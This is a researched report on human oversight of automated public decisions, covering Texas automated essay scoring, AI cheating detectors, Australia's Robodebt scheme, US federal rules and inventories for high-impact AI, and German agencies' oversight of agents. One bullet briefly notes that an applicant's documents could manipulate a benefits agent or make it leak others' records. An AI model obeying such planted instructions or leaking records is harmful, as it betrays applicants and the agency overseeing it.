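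The districts still got some of what they wanted from a 2025 law, House Bill 8, which requires people to rescore certain reading and writing tests from the 2027–28 school year without anyone having to request it. The Texas Education Agency started early, in December 2025, with essays by pupils one point below the next performance level, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The law also replaces STAAR, but the new tests would keep the same mix of automated and human scoring, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas legislature replaces STAAR Test with three new tests*.

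Simpler scoring rules also produce errors. In 2026 about 27,200 pupils got extra credit after experts reviewed very short typed answers, such as a single word. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that the automated engine had not scored any of these answers. The Texas Education Agency gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first".

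### One borderline essay in both systems

If a 15-year-old's essay has a good argument but a weak ending, experts could reasonably disagree about whether it deserves 1 or 2 points out of 3 for its ideas.

In Texas the engine imitates two human readers and adds up their scores. For the first reader, it might estimate a 55% chance of 1 point and a 45% chance of 2. For the second reader, it might estimate 50% for each. The possible totals are then:

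- **2 points:** 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5%
- **3 points:** 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 50%
- **4 points:** 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%

The engine assigns a 3 because that is the most likely total. If that score is among the least certain tenth, two people score the essay independently and their total becomes the result, which could be 2, 3 or 4. Otherwise the 3 remains the result for now.

Since December 2025, if the pupil fails by one point, a person rescores her essay without anyone having to ask. If she fails by two points, her parents or school have to request a rescore through the district. It costs $50, which the agency waives if the score changes. A rescore can't lower her score.

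In 2025 the district submitted the tests of 59 pupils at Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas for rescoring. Of these pupils, 22 got a higher score, and seven of those went from failing to passing. Some no longer had to take remedial English. The principal doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the $50 fee for a test whose score didn't change. The district could afford the risk, but its 5,420 requests cost about $176,000 if it paid for every unchanged test.

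In England a trained examiner would read the same essay and give it a mark, say 11 out of 20. If the pupil misses a grade by one mark, her school can ask the exam board for a review. The board typically charges around £50 per paper and refunds the fee if the grade changes. Schools can pass the fee on to families.

The English reviewer is also human, but may only correct marking errors. If 11 was a reasonable mark, the reviewer must keep it, even if he would have given 12. A correction can lower the mark as well as raise it. If the school still disagrees, it can appeal to the board and then ask Ofqual to check whether the board followed the proper procedures.

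So a borderline pupil might have a better chance of gaining a point in Texas, where a person scores the essay from scratch, than in England, where the original marker was also a person. The English system has the advantage that the school can ask what the examiner gave credit for. Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the main marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Texas has avoided much of this difficulty because its human scorers replace the engine's score and don't have to explain or defend it.

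### Marking and misconduct findings without an exam regulator

Teachers can use AI much more freely for homework and practice tests, because neither counts towards a qualification. The British government's 2025 guidance accepts AI for low-stakes marking as long as teachers check the results. One wrong mark on a quiz usually does little harm, but a series of them could put a pupil in a lower class, and no outside body would routinely look for the mistake. Ofqual does not regulate university exams, which universities set and mark themselves.

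Accusing a student of using AI to cheat can do much more harm. Many universities have used detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI. Detectors have changed since then, but even with a low error rate, a student's risk of being wrongly flagged grows with each essay. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, a student who submits 30 during a degree has about a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent.

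The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said these figures were overstated. It dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating and later stopped using its AI detector. Investigators caught mistakes, but students could wait months for a decision, some while applying for jobs.

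English exam boards work under more outside pressure here too. The regulator, Ofqual, advises them on what it means to take "all reasonable steps" against the misuse of AI (*Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment*, 2026). In 2025, students lost an entire GCSE or A level in 1,125 cases for breaking exam rules of any kind (Bauckham, *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026*, 2026).

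AI use is more common in schools than written policies on it. In a 2025 report, the American research organisation RAND found that about 53% of teachers of English, maths and science used AI for their work, but 45% of principals had a school or district policy or guidance on it. 34% of teachers reported a policy on AI and academic honesty. These policies don't necessarily require anyone to check an AI mark or a detector's result, so the share of schools with formal human oversight is probably lower still.

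Training teachers on AI depends partly on money. RAND found that 48% of American school districts had done so by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year earlier. The share was 67% in low-poverty districts and 39% in high-poverty ones. These figures are two years old, and the shares have probably risen since. The gap still fits the capacity explanation well, because districts had no general federal duty to provide the training.

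### Regulation, money and damages

Ofqual's rule probably keeps English boards from using AI as a marker. Suppliers are ready to sell it to them. In a blog post, *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, the assessment company RM describes adding AI marking to its platform and notes that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual allows. However, English pupils still take most exams with pen and paper, which makes automated marking harder, so removing the rule would not quickly bring England to Texas's level of automated scoring.

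In Texas the same agency writes the scoring rules, hires the contractors and handles requests for a rescore. No regulator like Ofqual oversees it, yet it still has people score more than a quarter of the answers. The engine is trained on human scores, and the agency needs evidence it can defend in court. Formal oversight can therefore have reasons other than regulation. But the agency can decide how much human scoring is enough, and it benefits from needing fewer scorers.

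School ratings also give districts a strong reason to pay for rescores, because poor scores can lead to a school's closure or a state takeover of its district. Arlington requested 4,370 rescores in 2025, according to Audacy's *Arlington ISD plans appeal of STAAR test results*, and The Dallas Express reports that it spent more than $200,000. These requests help pupils whose extra points might improve a rating, but a district has much less reason to pay for a pupil whose new score wouldn't change the rating.

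Liability to pupils has little influence in either place. In England the school enters a pupil for the exam, so she usually has no contract with the board. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess academic judgement. Even if she proves that a mark was wrong, she has to show that the error caused her a loss, such as a missed university place and the better-paid job that would have followed. In 2018 the High Court rejected a claim for about £1 million by Faiz Siddiqui, an Oxford graduate who blamed poor teaching for his degree result.

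American courts have mostly rejected claims for "educational malpractice" since a California case in 1976, partly because it is hard to say how well a pupil would have done otherwise. Texas law also protects school districts from negligence claims unless a motor vehicle was involved.

University students have somewhat better options because they have a contract with their university. In England and Wales they can also complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which can recommend compensation. It can consider whether a university relied on a detector without giving the student a fair chance to respond, but it won't decide whether an essay deserved a higher mark.

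A school pupil who successfully challenges a mark normally gets only a corrected score. The immediate cost to the exam board or the Texas agency is that of doing the review and losing the fee of about £50 or $50.

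## Australia's automated welfare debts

Wrong welfare debts have cost the Australian government hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation, whereas a wrong exam mark costs an exam board very little. From July 2015 to November 2019 the government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover money from people it had supposedly overpaid. It unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judgment that approved the latest compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Beach, 2026).

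Robodebt followed fixed rules, and its central calculation was a simple division, so it was not an AI agent. But it is probably the best documented case of a public body removing human checks, because a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 government documents about it.

### How a correct yearly income became a false debt

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Suppose a shop worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the financial year, or A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her A$13,000 that year.

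Robodebt divided the A$13,000 by 26 and treated her as earning A$500 in every fortnight, including those she spent on benefit. The real benefit rules are more complicated, but suppose she may earn A$100 a fortnight and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Her false debt is:

(A$500 − A$100) × 0.50 × 13 fortnights = A$2,600

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to A$2,860. She owes nothing.

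Income averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight of the year, but it goes wrong for people with casual or seasonal work, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, makes this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

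The woman would first get a letter telling her to go online and explain the difference between her records and the tax office's. The system would average her income if she didn't respond, or if she correctly confirmed that she had earned A$13,000. Nobody would warn her that confirming this figure could create a debt. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

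### The checks that staff used to make

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. The overview of the royal commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that a mismatch used to be only the start of an inquiry. Each year, staff chose the roughly 20,000 files most likely to involve large overpayments. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. The shop's records would have shown when the woman stopped working, and the officer would have closed the case.

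In its 2015 budget, the government planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. At 20,000 a year, staff would have needed 43 years to review them. The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from this measure, and they depended on keeping staff out of most cases. The estimate was unrealistic because staff had already reviewed 20,000 files for each year, and those files probably contained most of the money.

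Recipients now had to do the work that compliance officers had done. They had to show what they had earned each fortnight, for periods up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. Once the online system was fully running in September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files staff used to review in a year.

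The department had evidence from its own pilot that many of the debts were likely to be inaccurate. Only about 40% of people in the pilot had made contact, so the royal commission concluded that about 60% of the planned cases would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. According to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistleblower complained in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already provided. The official response dismissed the claims as incorrect, although the department recognised that it needed to introduce a manual check.

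Putting a person back into the process would not have been enough to prevent false debts. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data if the recipient didn't reply. An officer following that rule would have approved the woman's A$2,600 debt. Earlier officers could stop such debts because they could ask the employer for evidence and drop the case.

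### The warnings that officials ignored

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014, its lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told the responsible ministers that the plan would need new legislation. But a few weeks later, officials left averaging out of the proposal they prepared for the cabinet and falsely wrote that the way the government assessed income would not change.

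Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review individual benefit decisions. Several tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove that a person had been overpaid. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It never appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which could have settled the legal question, and the lower-level decisions were unpublished, which made them easier to ignore. Later review therefore did almost nothing for people who didn't appeal.

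The Commonwealth Ombudsman began his own investigation in early 2017. The Ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about government but cannot order a department to stop. Social Services falsely told him that Human Services had changed the plan to address the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. His investigation helped keep Robodebt going because he depended on the departments for information and they misled him.

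In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. No one finalised the draft or acted on it. The government changed course only after two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers advised in March that year that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt, so the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling.

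In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, reached much the same conclusion about averaging in general. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on averaged tax data. It then settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration that such data could not prove a debt.

### Thirteen years from the first debts to the last payments

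| Date | Financial or legal consequence | Time since July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | The government stops relying on averaging alone; recipients start a class action | 4 years 4 months |
| May 2020 | The government announces refunds | 4 years 10 months |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a A$112 million settlement | 5 years 11 months |
| June 2026 | The Federal Court approves a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million | 10 years 11 months |
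| July 2028 | The administrator expects to finish the individual payments | 13 years |

The refunds came almost five years after the scheme began, about as long as the period for which the government had budgeted for savings. The government announced them after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose the part of the class action about money it had wrongly kept.

The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the first settlement as a payment of interest to some of those affected, including their legal costs. The matter might have ended there without the royal commission, which a new government set up in August 2022. The commission's documents gave claimants grounds to allege "misfeasance in public office". To prove it, they would have had to show that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness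 of their actions and the likely harm. The claimants used the new evidence to challenge the first settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay more.

If the woman from the shop repaid her A$2,860 in early 2017, she should have got it back after the 2020 announcement and received a share of the first settlement in 2022. Under the new settlement, she can choose either a fixed payment of A$1,750, which should arrive by February 2027, about ten years after she paid, or an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for a psychiatric illness caused by the debt. People who never repaid anything can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused a loss. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

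A person who didn't register gets nothing from the new settlement. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, less than a third of the 433,000 people who received unlawful debts. Any money left over goes back to the government.

The New Daily puts the total cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion. According to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, this includes A$1.76 billion in debts that the government cancelled or refunded. The government had never collected about A$1 billion of this and had wrongly taken the other A$751 million or so. It also has to pay A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million under the two settlements, or about A$660 million at most. That maximum comes to roughly A$1,500 for each person with an unlawful debt, before subtracting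 legal and administrative costs.

### Few consequences for individual officials

The government pays all of this compensation, and none of the officials involved has to contribute. Beach thought that if the claim had gone to trial, holding the government responsible for its officials' conduct would have been easy, but proving what each official knew would have been harder.

In July 2023 the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates serious corruption. The anti-corruption commission decided in April 2024 to take no action (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026). Its inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the investigation began in April 2025.

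The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they prepared the cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators found that the other four, including Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had not engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

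Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation. Key admissions from it cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial, and investigators thought the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence.

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the public service, examined the cases of 16 people, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. In 2024 it found that 12 had breached the public service code of conduct. Many had already left the public service, which limited the penalties it could impose. In Britain, a financial regulator could have fined or banned a bank's senior managers for comparable failures even after they had changed jobs.

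### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, and departments should explain in plain language how their systems work and publish the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. None of these measures would require a person to approve a debt. Publishing the rules would have been an inexpensive and effective safeguard against Robodebt, since anyone with irregular work could have seen what was wrong with dividing annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

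The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a legal framework in late 2024, but Parliament does not appear to have passed one. The independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions in March 2026, in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (Chaney, 2026). But the anti-corruption commission considers that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how departments respond to the Ombudsman, which address the two deceptions the commission found.

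A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act creates a narrower duty. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and many companies must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. This covers simple programs as well as AI. But such a disclosure would not have told the woman how the department had calculated her debt.

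Federal agencies also have to follow a government policy on the responsible use of AI, which took effect in September 2024. They must name officials accountable for carrying out the policy and publish a statement on how they use AI. A stricter version from December 2025 adds accountable owners for individual uses, an internal register and impact assessments, with later deadlines for some of these duties. An accountable owner comes close to formal human oversight if that person can stop the system. But the policy is an instruction from the government to its own agencies, and a member of the public can't easily enforce it in court. It also might not cover a new Robodebt, because a program that only divides income by the number of fortnights probably doesn't count as AI.

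### Why the department removed its reviewers

Lack of capacity explains little of this. Human Services had officers who knew how to investigate a mismatch, and Social Services had lawyers who found the legal problem before the scheme began. The department had too few officers to investigate 866,857 cases, but it chose that number to meet its savings target. It later had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries because the online system worked so badly.

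Regulatory pressure is a better explanation, if we count enforcement as well as rules. Australia already had a binding rule that benefits depend on actual income, but it had no equivalent of a bank examiner to enforce it. The tribunal could correct only the debts that people brought to it, and the Ombudsman could only recommend changes. The Federal Court could rule on the averaging method itself, but only after someone with a debt of a few thousand dollars sued the government.

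The case also fits the liability explanation well. The department did little while it could collect money from people who didn't appeal, then stopped when it was about to lose in court, although the rule on income hadn't changed. It stopped before paying any compensation, so the prospect of a public ruling probably mattered more than the amount it might owe. Taxpayers funded the large payments, which came years after ministers had counted the savings. A bank's shareholders also pay for their managers' mistakes, but they can sell their shares or press for new managers.

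Politics also mattered, and none of these explanations fully accounts for it. Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and senior officials knew he wanted savings. When newspapers reported false debts in early 2017, ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics. A reviewer inside Human Services who rejected most averaged debts would have cancelled savings that the department's leaders had promised. To review debts properly, that person would probably have needed the right to report to someone outside the department.

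## Human oversight of high-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies face stricter written rules on overseeing AI agents than American banks do. The agencies' rules are binding and cover agents. Bank supervisors left agents out of their 2026 guidance on models, and the OCC's later framework creates no duties. But outside examiners inspect banks, while a federal agency largely decides for itself whether it has followed its rules.

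The rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, better known as M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration but kept many of the same safeguards.

### What makes AI "high-impact"

OMB's strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, including their access to credit, housing, education, jobs and critical government services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, such as deciding applications for important federal benefits, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. An agency can determine that such a use is not high-impact if an official explains in writing why it doesn't meet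 the definition.

Suppose an AI agent reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends refusing some of them, and an official signs each refusal. The agency could argue that the official's judgement, not the agent's recommendation, is the principal basis for the decision. That argument is weak if the official accepts 98 of every 100 recommendations after a quick look. OMB also states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The agency still has a reason to add a reviewer mainly to avoid the rules, as organisations do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

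Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would be harder to evade, but it would also cover an agent that only finds the right file.

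OMB's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program that divides annual income by 26, as Robodebt did, would therefore probably not count.

### The minimum practices and who can waive them

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deploying it
- assess its likely effects, have a colleague who did not help develop it review the assessment, and get a signature from the person accepting the risk
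- monitor it after deployment, with periodic human review where feasible
- train the staff who operate it to interpret its output and act on it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

OMB does not specify who must approve which decisions. Its example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act before anyone could approve it is reasonable, but a benefits agency could also argue that checking a sample of refusals each month is "suitable" oversight.

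Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The practices do not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

Only the chief AI officer can waive a practice. The officer must determine in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, and the officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

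These are sensible limits, but the chief AI officer must also promote AI in the agency. A bank would struggle to convince an examiner that its checks were independent if the executive in charge of launching models could exempt them from validation.

### Who checks the agency

The reviewer of an impact assessment works for the agency that wants to use the AI. OMB confirmed in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) that it is the only office to which agencies must report their AI uses. It can demand documents from agencies and helps decide their budgets, which gives it some power over them. However, it also wants them to adopt AI faster, and it doesn't routinely send examiners to read case files and question staff.

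The Federal Reserve is both a bank regulator and a government user of AI. Its examiners ask banks how they oversee AI agents, and it publishes a list of its own AI uses, the *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), under OMB's rules.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audits federal agencies. Most large agencies also have an independent inspector general, who investigates from within but also reports to Congress. Both can embarrass an agency, but neither can order it to switch off an AI system. In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) warned that the VA's health service had no formal mechanism for managing the risks of generative AI. A year earlier, President Trump had dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the VA's, which probably made their successors more cautious about criticising an agency.

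### What the 2025 inventories record

Federal agencies have to list their AI uses at least once a year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required them to publish the latest lists by 28 January 2026. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies do not take part, and other agencies can leave out national security systems and most basic research. They may also withhold details that the law protects from disclosure.

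OMB combined the lists into one file of 3,611 uses, including planned and retired ones. Agencies classed 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of OMB's file, gives these figures:

| Agency | High-impact uses | All reported uses |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 |
| Justice | 114 | 314 |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 |
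| Energy | 29 | 340 |
| Social Security Administration | 9 | 33 |
| Treasury, which includes the tax agency | 4 | 129 |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 |
| NASA | 1 | 425 |
| All others | 16 | 1,318 |

NASA says it has few high-impact uses of AI because most of its AI is still in research. It is harder to explain why Health and Human Services has only two, since the department runs Medicare and regulates medicines.

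Only high-impact uses that are fully deployed have to answer OMB's questions about safeguards. There are about 227 of these, judging from Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, who report that 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9%, left one of the questions blank. Combining that total with AI Analytics' counts gives this estimate:

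| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 99 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 100 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 100 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 99 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 99 |

The last column assumes that agencies answered only for deployed uses. They seem to have answered for a few others too, because Das and colleagues' figure for deployed uses with operator training, 18.1%, works out to 41 uses rather than 45. AI Analytics reports that agencies gave no answer for about 71% of high-impact uses, but that is a share of all 445. Among the uses for which agencies had to answer, the share is about 44%.

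The VA accounted for 94 of the 102 missing answers that Das and colleagues counted. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the VA later answered the questions for 90 deployed uses on its own website and moved four others out of deployment, which accounts for all 94. But the answers were still missing from OMB's file when AI Analytics used it to rebuild its tally in August 2026.

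Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk. Blank entries for the 94 uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could account for about half of these cases. Of the roughly 133 uses at other agencies, 28% had a fail-safe in place and 61% had one in development. Most agencies gave these answers before the April deadline, so an unfinished safeguard did not yet break the rules.

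None of these figures measures how many uses have human oversight. AI Analytics calls the fail-safe a "human failsafe", but OMB's question doesn't mention people, so an automatic shutdown could count. In 2024 OMB did ask whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and agencies answered "no" for more than 60% of uses, according to Das and colleagues. OMB dropped that question in 2025, so the public can't tell from the latest inventory whether a person approves, watches or later reviews the decisions of any of the 445 high-impact uses, unless the agency mentions it.

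Earlier inventories also had serious errors. GAO found that some lacked required information, such as whether a system was already in use, and that two listed systems that were not AI. Das and colleagues cite GAO's finding that 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed were incomplete or inaccurate.

### Uses that stopped being high-impact

An agency can avoid the questions about safeguards by reclassifying an AI use. To find out how often agencies reclassified uses, Das and colleagues matched 1,332 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. They first matched uses with identical identifiers and titles. They then used software to find pairs with similar names and descriptions, and one researcher checked the most likely pairs by hand.

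Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had put in the highest risk category in 2024, 44 were no longer high-impact in 2025. Some of these changes were probably justified, because OMB had changed the definition. But agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact", which didn't require a reason, and 18 of those entries contained none.

Another 110 uses in the 2025 inventory were of a kind that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but agencies had decided they were not. Agencies had to justify these decisions in writing. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, and that sentence did little more than negate OMB's definition of high-impact AI.

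Agencies can also disagree about whether the same tool is high-impact. PATTERN estimates how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact in 2025, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Both belong to the Justice Department, so a single outside reviewer could easily have noticed the inconsistency.

Agencies made more changes around the April deadline, when FedScoop contacted 28 of them. The Labor Department said that all its active high-risk uses complied and that it had paused or stopped any that did not. NASA said it had proper guardrails for its one high-impact use, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Energy Department reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which seems reasonable for a general office tool.

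The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which together report 169 high-impact uses, had not posted updates. Before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. OMB does not appear to have publicly ordered either department to stop using anything.

Waivers were very rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a tool that searches Los Alamos National Laboratory documents for lessons learned. The chief AI officer had waived the tool's independent review, even though the department did not classify it as high-impact and so did not need a waiver. Agencies have little reason to request and publish a waiver if they can reclassify the use or leave a safeguard "in progress".

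### An AI agent at the tax agency

In November 2025 the trade publication Tax Notes reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was introducing AI agents built with Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce. The offices due to use them included the Office of Appeals, which settles disputes between taxpayers and the agency. Salesforce said the agents would help staff handle requests faster but people would still make the final decisions, an arrangement this report calls prior approval.

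The IRS introduced the AI agents after large staff cuts. The inspector general for tax administration counted about 103,000 IRS employees in early 2025 and about 77,000 by May, a drop of a quarter.

Suppose a plumber disputes a $6,000 tax bill and sends the Office of Appeals 140 pages of receipts. An AI agent collects his records, summarises the dispute and drafts a decision for an appeals officer. The agent can't read a faint receipt for a van, so it writes in the summary that he has no proof of the purchase. An officer who checks the receipt will probably see the mistake, but one who reads only the summary will reject his claim.

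Suppose the officer used to have six hours for each case. If her office loses a quarter of its officers and the number of cases stays the same, each remaining officer has a third more cases and only 4.5 hours for each. An agent that saves two hours of searching and typing per case would more than make up for the cuts. But if it saves those two hours because she no longer reads the receipts, she loses her chance to catch its errors.

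In 2025, the Social Security Administration planned to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. It uses AI models to direct staff to particular cases. Das and colleagues describe one that identifies disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly. Others flag decisions that are likely to be wrong, so that someone reviews them again. These models are not agents. They could help a shrinking staff catch more errors than random checks would. But a person whose strong claim the first model fails to identify may wait much longer, even though no official has denied it.

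Agencies also need specialists who can test these systems. Brookings found 318 federal job advertisements that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between January 2025 and its April 2026 report. Many of the specialists hired in 2024 were still on probation when the cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies reported who did the development. An agency without its own specialists may have to rely on a contractor's word that the product works.

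### One-off approvals in German public bodies

Interviews in Germany suggest that the way public bodies organise their checks may be as much of a problem as a shortage of staff. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. From earlier research, they had identified five tasks in governing agents. For an agent that handles benefit applications, these would be:

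- **Distributed implementation:** agreeing which department is responsible for the software, the data and the decisions.
- **Evaluation:** testing the whole agent on realistic cases before using it, and comparing it with how staff do the work.
- **Security:** preventing an applicant's documents from manipulating the agent or making it leak other people's records.
- **Visibility:** letting staff see what the agent is doing and step in.
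- **Auditing:** having someone independent check that the other tasks are done properly.

The officials described a system poorly suited to these tasks. Separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and some could veto a project. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when starting a project or using a new type of data. Once a unit gave its approval, checking generally stopped. Some officials admitted to reducing a project's scope before the compliance units saw it. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI.

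A one-off approval of a benefits agent can soon be out of date, because the supplier may change the underlying model, as it can with a bank's agent. A compliance unit also couldn't review every decision. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the departments that use agents to do more of the oversight, with some central coordination.

Involving caseworkers in oversight makes sense because an experienced caseworker is much more likely than a data protection officer to notice a strange refusal. But the officials said that staff outside digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills. Giving caseworkers another duty without more time would probably improve formal oversight more than effective oversight.

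Six interviews are weak evidence about public bodies in general. The officials had all taken an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably knew more about the subject than most of their colleagues. They mainly described how their agencies handled existing digital projects, so the conclusion about agents is a plausible prediction rather than an observed result. British financial firms also reported approvals before launch far more often than continuous monitoring, so one-off approval isn't unique to the public sector.

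Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) argue in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* that public bodies face extra constraints, including fixed budgets, slow purchasing and civil service rules on staffing. They also describe a "governance vacuum", in which no department is responsible when AI causes an incident. Their paper presents no new data, but fixed budgets are an obvious obstacle for an agency that needs more reviewers partway through the budget year.

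### What a wronged person can obtain

If the Social Security Administration wrongly denies a woman's disability claim after an AI system overlooks a medical report, she can ask the agency to reconsider. She can then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but decides cases independently. If she loses there, she can go to the agency's Appeals Council and then to a federal court.

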